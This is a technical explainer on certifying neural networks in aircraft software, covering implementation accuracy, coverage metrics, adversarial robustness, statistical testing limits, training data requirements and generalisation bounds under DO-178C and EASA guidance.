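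The same report compares pruning, which removes weights that contribute little to the output, with removing dead code from a program. Pruning can often delete more than 90 per cent of a network with little effect on performance. The comparison is only partly right. Dead code never runs, so removing it doesn't change what the program does. Pruning keeps the weights that affect the output most, so it would not remove a preference for the middle of the image, which would depend on those weights.

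### What explanations can and cannot do for the developer

If engineers could interpret a network, they could restore the missing link. EASA distinguishes developer explainability, which is for the people who develop and certify a system, from explanations for the pilots who use it. The best-known developer tool for vision systems is the heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Engineers can also extract approximate rules from the network. Researchers have found that the first layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and later layers to more complex shapes.

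A heat map could well expose the runway network's bias towards the middle of the image. If the map highlights the centre even when only grass is there, the developer has found a fault and can collect better data. Developers of self-driving cars already use such maps to check what a network responds to when it steers.

However, a heat map applies to only one image. Even if the maps highlight the runway markings in a thousand pictures, the network may rely on something else in the next one. Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that these methods let developers test hypotheses about a network but not extract hard rules from it. A low-level requirement is a hard rule that covers every input, so an explanation would have to be equally complete to replace it. Rule extraction comes closest to a low-level requirement in form, but if the extracted rules only approximate the network, they may miss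 the unintended behaviour.

Explanations can therefore help developers find faults, but they are weak evidence that none remain. EASA allows for this in its guidance and expects additional safety measures where developers cannot get full insight into a model.

### From the training computer to the flight computer

Engineers train the network on powerful computers, using software that changes often and was not designed for aircraft. The flight computer is smaller and needs a program that meets DO-178C. To move the network to the flight computer, engineers export it to a neutral file format, often choose a more compact number format, generate source code and compile it. Each step can change the results slightly, so NASA recommends separate evidence for the model during development, the finished model and its executable version.

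Number format can matter even in a tiny network. With its exact weights and readings of 259 and 257 knots, the two-neuron network should output 2. The format bfloat16, which is popular for machine learning because it takes up little memory, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Under the usual rounding rule, 259 becomes 260 and 257 becomes 256, so the network outputs 4.

The order of the additions matters too. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

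A developer could avoid the whole issue by making the flight computer reproduce the original results to the last bit. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, consider this very costly, because it means reconstructing every detail of the training software, and the work is out of date when that software changes. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguishes four levels of detail at which engineers can describe a network:

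| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas | Number format |
| 1 | Also the number format and what happens when a number is too large for it | Order of operations |
| 2 | Also the order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as the exponential | Rounding inside the processor |
| 3 | Also which registers and arithmetic units the processor uses | Nothing |

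### Semantics preservation: definition and method

Valot and colleagues suggest accepting small differences that do no harm. By their definition, an implementation preserves the semantics, or meaning, of a trained model if it follows the model's description and still meets every accuracy requirement the trained model met. One requirement might be that the average error stays below some limit R.

The method divides the work between two teams. The designers of the model show that it meets the requirement with something to spare, a budget g. The engineers who put it on the aircraft show that their version never differs from the trained model by more than a margin ε. The margin and the budget have to fit together so that

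error of trained model ≤ R − g, and largest difference ≤ ε, imply error of installed model ≤ R.

One of the test cases estimates the weight of a helicopter in flight. The trained model had an average absolute error of 0.053 on its output scale, and the limit was 0.07. If installing the model changes no output by more than ε, the average error cannot grow by more than ε, so the margin is 0.07 − 0.053 = 0.017. The team repeated this for eight measures of accuracy and used the smallest margin, 0.008. The engineers can then check the installed version without knowing the correct answers, by comparing its outputs with those of the trained model.

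The second test case estimates the loads on a helicopter, with a margin of 0.015. The team used 4,288 samples for the first case and 2,000 for the second. It ran 32-bit versions of both on an NXP T1042 embedded processor and tried the more compact formats on an Intel server.

| Number format | Weight estimator: largest difference | Load estimator: largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 (pass) | 0.0000007 (pass) |
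| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 (pass) | 0.002 (pass) |
| bfloat16 | 0.02 (fail) | 0.01 (fail) |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 (pass) | 0.002 (pass) |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 (pass) | 0.01 (fail) |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 (fail) | 0.03 (fail) |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 (fail) | 0.1 (fail) |

The 32-bit result is very strong, with differences thousands of times smaller than the margin. The verdicts on the compact formats are less certain because two of the load estimator's results appear as failures at 0.01, although the stated margin is 0.015.

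The formula behind the strictest margins also contains a mistake. For the squared error, the team sets the budget at ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the average error with its sign. Suppose a model is wrong by +0.1 on one sample and by −0.1 on another. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. If the implementation shifts the first result by +0.01 and the second by −0.01, the errors grow to ±0.11 and the mean squared error rises by 0.0021 to 0.0121, but the formula allows for an increase of only 0.0001. Using the average absolute error in place of the bias gives the correct figure. On the published accuracy figures, this correction reduces both margins to roughly 0.003. The 32-bit versions still pass easily, but it is no longer clear whether 16-bit floating point passes for the weight estimator.

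Another limitation, which Valot and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured the differences only on test samples. A rare input could produce a larger difference, and they leave a proof of the margin to future work. Their test cases are also limited to calculations that produce one or a few numbers. For a runway detector, the method would use the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes. They derived formulas for this but did not test a vision network.

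### Generating the code

Valot and colleagues used ONNX to get from the trained model to source code. ONNX is a widely supported file format that describes a network as a chain of operations, but it leaves out important details of some operations and doesn't specify what happens when a number is too large for its numeric format. A working group is writing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

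For the load estimator, two open-source generators, ACETONE and onnx2c, turned the ONNX file into C code. Both C programs differed from the trained model by the same tiny amount. Neither generator could handle the weight estimator, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, so the team rebuilt it by hand in Scade, a commercial tool for designing avionics software. The team also had to adjust the exported files each time to suit the generators. These manual steps can introduce errors, and the team warns that without a qualified tool, enough service experience or a review, nobody can be sure the converted model is equivalent to the original.

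AIDGE, an open-source platform under development in France, aims to cover the whole process from training to source code with one set of tools. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues object that the common training platforms use proprietary or opaque modules to put a network on its target hardware. They want every operation in AIDGE to give the same result when repeated, and each layer to keep the same label from the trained model to the generated code. An engineer could then trace the program in the aircraft back to the exact part of the network it implements. These are aims from a preliminary analysis, not test results. The labels would also begin at the trained model, so they would not supply the missing link above it.

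### Execution time and hardware

A correct answer is of little use if it arrives too late. Flight computers usually give each program a fixed time slot, so developers have to find the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take to run on its actual hardware.

Neural networks are fairly easy to time. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 neurons needs 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, whatever the image shows. Many hand-written programs are harder to time because they take different paths for different inputs.

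The difficulty comes from the hardware. Suppose each operation takes a nanosecond, so this layer takes 10 microseconds. Its 5,000 weights occupy 20,000 bytes, which fit into the cache, the small fast memory next to the processor. If another program has just replaced them there, the processor has to fetch the weights from main memory in about 313 blocks of 64 bytes. At 100 nanoseconds per block, that adds 31 microseconds, so the layer takes about four times as long. If several processor cores share the memory, the delay also depends on what the other cores are doing.

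Pagetti, in *towards AI-based applications certification*, reports work in Toulouse on an implementation process that preserves a network's semantics and makes its worst-case execution time computable. Perotto and colleagues suggest that AIDGE could estimate this time from a description of the hardware, including its cores, caches and bus speed. Valot and colleagues published results for accuracy but not for execution time.

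Large vision networks may be too slow for an ordinary flight computer. Outside aviation, developers run them on graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations in parallel. These chips make both problems worse, because the order of the additions may vary and the timing depends on internal scheduling that outsiders often cannot inspect. Luettig and colleagues list several obstacles to certifying hardware for machine learning: multiple cores, features that make timing hard to predict, new kinds of memory, and manufacturers' reluctance to disclose the internal design.

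A neural network could run on an existing flight computer, on a special chip inside that computer, or on a separate device connected to it by a data bus. The existing computer needs no new hardware approval but has limited speed and memory. The chip would have to meet the highest level of any function in the computer, typically level A. The separate device only has to meet the level of its own function, and the flight computer can check its output. For a demanding vision function at level C, the separate device looks like the most practical choice.

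Open hardware could remove the problem of secrecy because anyone can inspect the design, but someone still has to produce the certification evidence. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip design for neural networks with a compiler that its developers intend to align with DO-178C and DO-254.

The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE treats graphics processors more simply, as "random hardware", which presumably means that the usual analysis of random failures covers them. That analysis would account for a chip that wears out, but it would not show that a working chip always finishes on time or adds numbers in the same order.

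## Why tests and code coverage say little about a neural network

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to its requirements, so tests have to provide much of the evidence that the network works. Developers of hand-written software use structural coverage to judge whether their tests are thorough. But a single test can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network, even if the network is badly wrong.

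### What structural coverage is for

Under DO-178C, developers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. A tool then records which parts of the code those tests ran. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that developers need both steps because tests based on requirements can show that a program does what it should, but may never run code that no requirement mentions. Coverage analysis finds this code. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, add that coverage analysis generally misses a function that the programmer forgot to write, because there is no code to leave untested.

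If some code did not run during testing, the developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may not belong in the program. They can't write the missing test from the code, because they would tend to take whatever the code does as the correct answer.

DO-178C uses three measures of coverage:

| Measure | What the tests have to do | Levels that require it |
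|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B and C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A and B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself | A |

Suppose a warning should come on if two airspeed readings differ by more than 10 knots or if a sensor reports a fault. This is one decision with two conditions. One test has a large gap between the readings and no sensor fault, so the warning should come on. Another has a small gap and no fault, so it should stay off. These two tests achieve decision coverage, but the program would pass them even if the programmer had forgotten the second condition. MC/DC requires a third test, with a small gap and a sensor fault, which exposes the mistake.

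MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report on 20,256 logical expressions in the software of five level A avionics units from 1995. About 81 per cent had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

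### Full coverage from a single test

In the two-neuron network that computes the distance between two airspeed readings, both neurons use the function max(0, s). A programmer would normally write this function once, with one branch that returns s if s is greater than 0 and another that returns 0 otherwise. With the input (1, 0), the first neuron calls the function with s = 1 and the second calls it with s = −1, so both branches run. The rest of the code is multiplication and addition, which runs every time, so this one test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and, because the decision has only one condition, MC/DC.

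Suppose training went wrong and the network computes y = h1 − h2 instead of y = h1 + h2. For the input (1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so y is correctly 1 and the faulty network passes the test with full coverage. But for (0, 1), it outputs −1 instead of 1. In the aircraft, a warning that comes on when y exceeds 10 would stay off no matter how far the second sensor read above the first.

In a hand-written version, the programmer might use one branch for x1 > x2 and another for the opposite case. The test (1, 0) would run only the first branch, so decision coverage would require a test of the second, which contains the fault. Coverage works in this version because different behaviour has different code. In a network, the same few lines of code produce all the behaviour, and the differences are in the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that a single test case can give a network 100 per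 cent coverage.

The result also depends on how the programmer writes the network. If each neuron had its own copy of the max function, full coverage would require both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second test would reveal the wrong sign. This suggests measuring coverage for each neuron instead of each line of code.

### Measuring coverage in the network itself

Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). This is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. Running all 10,000 images in a standard test set through three networks that read handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of their neurons.

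Researchers soon proposed finer measures. One divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another counts outputs outside the range seen in training. Others adapt MC/DC, such as *sign-sign coverage*, which requires tests in which a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer (*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, 2020). Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool for six of these measures and applied it to several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps steer a taxiing aircraft (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022). The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists others, some as recent as 2024.

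These measures can still miss an obvious fault. Suppose training leaves out the two negative weights, so that h1 = max(0, x1) and h2 = max(0, x2). For positive readings, the network now adds the two airspeeds instead of subtracting them. It still gives the correct outputs of 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). These three tests reach full coverage because they switch each neuron on and off, and each neuron independently switches the output on and off, much as in MC/DC. But they miss a fault that any realistic pair of airspeeds would expose. For readings of 250 and 246 knots, the network outputs 496 instead of 4.

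Early experiments on whether higher coverage helps to find faults were discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. They used two algorithms that search for small changes to an image that make the network fail, and modified them to activate more neurons as well. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and failures, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team concluded that developers should not make neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they did not conclude that it is useless.

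*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tests with high coverage had probably found many failures in earlier, more favourable studies because the researchers had searched for failures, not because coverage was high. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

Newer measures have not solved the problem. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding a test can lower NLC, which should never happen with a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5,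 although the tests are now more thorough. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues ignored tests that lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim's team shuffled the same test images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot tell from it when to stop testing.

The most direct recent experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested seven coverage measures on five language models. For the main comparison, the researchers took 5,000 inputs that a model had answered correctly and altered each one slightly in two ways, one that left the answer correct and one that made it wrong. A measure that is sensitive to faults should rise much more when the harmful alterations are added to the test set than when the harmless ones are. On average, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage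 points. For one group of models, a measure of unusually high or low neuron outputs rose by 21.6 points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Many differences were statistically significant but too small to be of much use. The measures were better at indicating whether a test set was varied, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations.

Language models differ greatly from the small networks that manufacturers want to certify first, and nearly all these experiments count only deliberately altered inputs as faults. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody has a comprehensive collection of real network faults on which to compare the measures. The evidence therefore does not rule out a measure that would find the faults that matter in an avionics network. A more basic difficulty is that a neuron, unlike a line of ordinary code, cannot be traced to a requirement,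 so if it never switches on, the developers cannot tell whether they have missed a test.

### Why a test may reveal nothing about nearby inputs

A tester cannot try every input, so each test has to represent many similar inputs. With hand-written code, the tester can see which inputs are handled the same way. If a program compares the gap between two airspeeds with 10 knots, gaps of 11, 50 and 200 all follow the same path through the code. Tests on either side of 10 and a few others are enough.

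A network has no such visible groups, and a tiny change can move an input across a boundary that nobody knew about. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a language model judged whether two questions had the same meaning. Changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In images, the alteration is often invisible.

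Suppose a network decides whether an image shows a runway by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The answer is "runway" if the sum is positive, and for a certain image the sum is 0.5. Someone then darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.5. The answer is now "no runway", although a person would see the same picture.

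Random noise hardly ever changes the answer. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.01, a fiftieth of what is needed. A tester could add such noise a million times and conclude that the network is robust. Real networks have many layers, but small changes can add up in them in a similar way.

Engineers can use one test to check nearby inputs too if they know how fast the output can change. In the correct two-neuron network, changing each reading by half a knot changes the output by at most 1 knot. Testing every pair of whole-knot readings from 0 to 500 would take about 250,000 tests, and every other pair in that range would be within half a knot of a tested pair in each reading. This method is impractical for the runway image. Since the sum is 0.5, the answer is certain to stay the same only if every pixel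 changes by less than 0.005. Covering every possible image that closely would mean testing every combination of 100 values for each of the 10,000 pixels, or 100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tests. Most of those images are noise that no camera will record, but nobody can list the ones that a camera might record.

How much adversarial examples matter in flight is debatable. Only a deliberate attack would adjust 10,000 pixels to suit the weights of one network, and Kim and colleagues consider correct behaviour in ordinary and borderline cases at least as important as resistance to such attacks. But rain on the lens, glare and sensor faults also change many pixels in a pattern, unlike random noise. An adversarial example proves that a network can fail close to an input it handles correctly, but doesn't show how often this will happen in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has therefore included sensitivity,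 the change in output for a small change in input, among the properties it expects applicants to set requirements for and demonstrate.

Software can generate millions of altered inputs, but testers need to know the correct output for each, which is called the oracle problem. A common way around it, mentioned in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), is metamorphic testing. Testers check whether the outputs for related inputs compare as they should, even if they do not know what any one output should be. For example, swapping the two airspeed readings should not change the distance between them. This check would reveal the network with the wrong sign. The network that adds the readings would pass it, but would fail a second check that the distance stays the same when both readings rise by 10 knots.

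### How many hours of testing would be enough

Testers do not need to rely on neighbouring inputs if they draw their tests at random from real operations. They can then estimate how often the system fails without understanding how it works, so the method suits a neural network.

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If λ is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. To find the highest rate still compatible with such a run at 95 per cent confidence, the tester sets this probability to 5 per cent:

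e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can therefore claim a rate of at most about 0.003 per hour. The limits for the different failure classes require much longer tests:

| Failure class | Highest allowed probability per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
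| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement in the last row to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers correct the fault, they have a different system and, strictly speaking, have to restart the test. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining to correct one mistake can change any of the weights and cause errors on inputs the network used to handle correctly.

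In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the argument for life-critical software and explained why using two different programs does not solve the problem. If each program has run for 100,000 hours without failing, the test supports a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that both fail in the same hour is then about 10⁻⁹, provided they fail independently. But testers also have to demonstrate that independence. If some rare condition defeats both programs once in a hundred million hours, the true probability is ten times higher, and a test of 100,000 hours will almost certainly not reveal it. The same applies to two neural networks that read the same image.

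Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a tester should believe after a successful test. If the tester initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of T/(T + s) of running for another s hours without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

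These limits also apply to hand-written software, and they partly explain why the industry relies on other evidence. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the usual statistical methods of quality assurance "do not apply to software", and gave this as one reason for relying on structural coverage. Structural coverage loses most of its benefit when the software is a neural network.

### Prior evidence, simulation and less critical functions

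One response is that testers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know that the design is simple, that reviewers have checked it or that a similar system has worked well for years. Suppose this evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that the program has a fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. If the fault exists, the chance of running for 50,000 hours without a failure is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. After such a run, the probability of the fault falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

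For a fault that appears once in 10 million hours, however, the same run leaves the probability at almost exactly 10 per cent. Testing is good at eliminating common faults, but confidence that there are no rare ones requires other evidence. For hand-written software, that evidence comes largely from tracing the code to its requirements. A vision network lacks this evidence, and its developers usually know that it makes some mistakes. The case is better for a small network that imitates an existing algorithm, because the algorithm can supply the correct answer for any test input.

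Airlines could also collect experience by running a network on their aircraft without using its output. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would log about 3 million hours in a year. If the network made no serious mistakes in that time, this would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still a thousand times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. Somebody would have to check the network's output throughout.

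Simulation is much faster. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at ten times real speed, can complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Testers can also concentrate on difficult conditions. For example, low sun on a wet runway might occur in one approach in 10,000. If the network handles 3 million simulated approaches in these conditions without failing, its failure rate there is at most about 10⁻⁶ per approach. Because the conditions are rare, they then add at most about 10⁻¹⁰ to the overall failure rate per approach. A random sample would need about 30 billion approaches to include as many of these cases.

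The result depends on how accurately the simulator represents the real world. If it leaves out a reflection that occurs once in a million flight hours and always confuses the network, the simulation may show no failures in 3 billion hours while the true rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The simulator must also get the frequency of each condition right. If it misjudges how often low sun meets a wet runway by a factor of ten, that part of the result is wrong by the same factor. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* bases tests on a probabilistic model of the conditions in which the system will operate. Such a model makes the assumptions explicit, but engineers still need data on very rare conditions to confirm them. Simulation is therefore more convincing for finding faults and comparing versions of a network than for proving a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

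The remaining option is to choose a function that can tolerate a higher failure rate. For minor failure conditions, about 3,000 hours without a failure are enough, which an ordinary test programme can provide. This is one reason to start at level D, as Collins Aerospace did with its network for recommending cruising altitudes. Level C requires 300,000 hours, which is difficult but possible with a large fleet or a trustworthy simulator. For a more critical function, designers can add a conventional monitor or backup so that a network failure alone does not endanger the aircraft. The network's required failure rate then depends on how reliably the other equipment detects its errors.

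## Training data and what can be promised about unseen inputs

Developers can test a neural network on only a small sample of the inputs it will receive in service. They can use statistics to infer from this sample how the network will behave on untested inputs, but only if they collected the sample properly and did not use it to develop the network.

### From operating conditions to data requirements

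The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a function is meant to work. For the function that finds the runway in a camera image, it might include approach angles from 2.5 to 4.5 degrees, a range of runway widths, and limits on distance and weather. In its 2024 concept paper, which is not yet binding, EASA also asks developers to include conditions that matter only to the sensor, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. The range of one parameter may depend on another. For example, the function might accept fog only within one kilometre of the runway.

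Experts on the aircraft system review the ODD, and the developers derive data requirements from it. These are the four that matter most for the statistics:

| Requirement | Meaning for the runway images | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every part of the ODD has enough images | Divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each |
| Representativeness | Each condition is as common in the data as in service | Compare the two distributions with a statistical test |
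| Accuracy | The labels and recorded conditions are correct | Have a second person label some of the images again |
| Independence | The test images had no influence on the network | Set them aside before training and trace every image to its source |

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar list for NASA and adds that the data must be relevant. It leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

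### Checking the data

The Swiss company Daedalean checked the completeness of the data set for a camera-based landing aid that it studied with the FAA. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 cells. About 700 of them contained data. The empty cells mostly represented dangerous situations that test pilots avoid, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The data also lacked desert backgrounds, runways wider than 50 metres and enough bad weather. The team concluded that the data set was not complete enough, which it had expected for a project of this size.

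A cell counts as filled even if it contains only one image, so 70 per cent is a generous figure. Six parameters with ten intervals each also give a million cells, and ten parameters give ten billion. At the end of development, EASA therefore asks for the network's performance to be evaluated for every pair of ODD parameters, rather than for every combination of all of them. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 100 cells each, or 4,500 cells. That is practical, but it can miss a fault that appears only when snow, low sun and a steep approach coincide.

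The chi-square test is a standard way to check whether a data set is representative. Suppose 70 per cent of approaches take place in fair weather, 20 per cent in rain and 10 per cent in fog, but a set of 1,000 images contains 800 of fair weather, 150 of rain and 50 of fog. The test squares each difference from the expected number, divides it by that number and adds up the results: 100²/700 + 50²/200 + 50²/100 ≈ 52. With three categories, chance alone produces a value above 6 only about one time in twenty, so this set clearly has too little fog.

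The test works only for conditions that somebody has recorded, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image. One suggestion is to use a program that estimates whether a data set comes from the right domain, but the developers would then have to show that this program is reliable too.

To check the accuracy of the labels, a second person might relabel 300 images. If all 300 original labels are correct, the error rate in the whole set is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Wrong labels limit what a test can measure. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. Errors can also come from outside the training data. In one of Daedalean's two test flights, the guidance was slightly off because the runway database contained incorrect data.

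Independence means, at a minimum, that the test set shares no data with the sets used to develop the network. EASA may accept some overlap in less critical applications. Overlap is convenient for developers but weakens the evidence, because a network can give the right answers for shared images by memorising them.

### The generalisation gap

A network that has memorised its training images makes no mistakes on them but may be useless on any others. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's expected error rate in service and its error rate on the training data. If a network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of the training images and 2 per cent of the images in service, the gap is 1.5 percentage points.

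Developers cannot know the error rate in service in advance, so they look for a bound, a statement that the gap between this rate and the measured one is smaller than some value ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The simplest bound comes from measuring the error rate on an independent test set, without using the training data.

Suppose that the network is fixed and the developers draw n test images at random from the conditions of service. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the test is misleading:

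P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep this chance below δ, the developers set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For δ = 0.000001, or one in a million, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5. The table shows how many images this requires and how long labeling them takes at one minute each.

| Margin of error ε | Test images needed | Time for labelling |
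|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (one percentage point) | 72,500 | 1,200 hours |
| 0.001 | 7.25 million | 121,000 hours |
| 0.0001 | 725 million | 12 million hours |

A margin a hundred times smaller requires ten thousand times as many images, because n depends on the square of ε. Greater confidence requires far fewer additional images. Reducing δ from one in a million to one in a billion raises the first figure only to about 107,000.

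δ limits the probability that the error rate measured on a random test set is off by a chosen margin or more, and should not be confused with the network's failure rate. If a million developers each tested a network on their own random set of 72,500 images, we would expect at most about one to get a result that is off by a percentage point or more. A network tested this way may still be wrong on one image in fifty. Even a margin of 0.0001 per image is far too wide to show that a network meets the failure rates per flight hour that critical functions require.

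Hoeffding's inequality also requires more test images than necessary for networks that rarely fail, because it allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50 per cent. If the network makes no mistakes in the test, about 138,000 images are enough to show with the same confidence that its error rate is below 0.0001, but few vision networks will get that many images right in a row.

A network that imitates an existing algorithm needs no hand labelling, and a computer can check 725 million inputs in about 12 minutes at a million per second. EASA therefore allows the test set for such a network to come entirely from an accurate model. The developers must still sample inputs in the same proportions as they occur in flight.

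### Why bounds that cover training are weaker

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies in this form if the developers use the same images to choose the network. With 1,000 candidates, the best score is probably partly due to luck. The developers have to replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ) to guard against a misleading result for any of M candidates. For 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.01, that raises the number of images from 72,500 to 107,000, which is still manageable.

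Training, however, chooses from far more candidates. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The same formula, applied to all of them, requires about 111 billion training examples. With a million examples, it guarantees only that the error rate in service is within 333 percentage points of the error rate in training, which tells us nothing because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

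Statisticians have better methods than counting settings. One uses the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a type of network can label in every possible way. EASA gives this version of the bound:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

For a small model with d = 100 and a million training examples, the bound is about 3 percentage points. For a network with d = 1,000,000 and ten million examples, it is 55 points, which is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing at random between two answers.

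According to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, developers can often calculate in advance how many examples will keep the gap between a network's error on training data and its error on unseen data below a chosen size, whatever the distribution of the data. These bounds are weak because they are so general. They must also cover every network of the given type, including those that merely memorise their training data, so a bound too loose to be useful is no evidence that a particular network generalises badly. EASA mentions compressing a network as one way to get a stronger bound, and testing on a large independent dataset as an alternative that avoids the problem of weak bounds.

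### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that show errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. It arranges these activities in a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. The W goes down and up twice, once for the trained network and once for the version in the flight computer.

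1. **Requirements.** The developers write the requirements for the network, including its ODD and data requirements. They report any that do not follow from a higher-level requirement to the safety engineers.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and clean the data and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the type of network, the training algorithm and the acceptable error. They also state a bound on the generalisation gap.
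4. **Training.** They train candidate networks, compare them on the validation set and repeat this until one is good enough.
5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the chosen network on the test set and check the bound from step 3. They also try fog, sensor noise, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial examples, and check whether small changes in the training data lead to a very different network.
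6. **Implementation.** They freeze the network and convert it for the flight computer.
7. **Verification of the installed version.** They repeat the evaluation on the flight computer and test the network together with its sensors.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data met its requirements, that the test set covered the whole ODD and that the tests covered every requirement.
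9. **Requirements verification.** They show by conventional methods that the complete system meets its requirements.

If step 5 fails, the developers must return to the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the developers now know which images the network got wrong and may adjust the network to fit them. They would then need a new test set, which takes another 72,500 images for a margin of one percentage point.

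Much of this is ordinary engineering discipline applied to data, and a reviewer can check whether a developer has followed it. But for a large network, perhaps nobody can supply a useful bound in step 3.

### What CoDANN and MLEAP found

The W-shaped process comes from EASA and Daedalean's joint project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. They examined many kinds of generalisation bounds. Citing the project's report, EASA concludes that bounds for large models are often too wide to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

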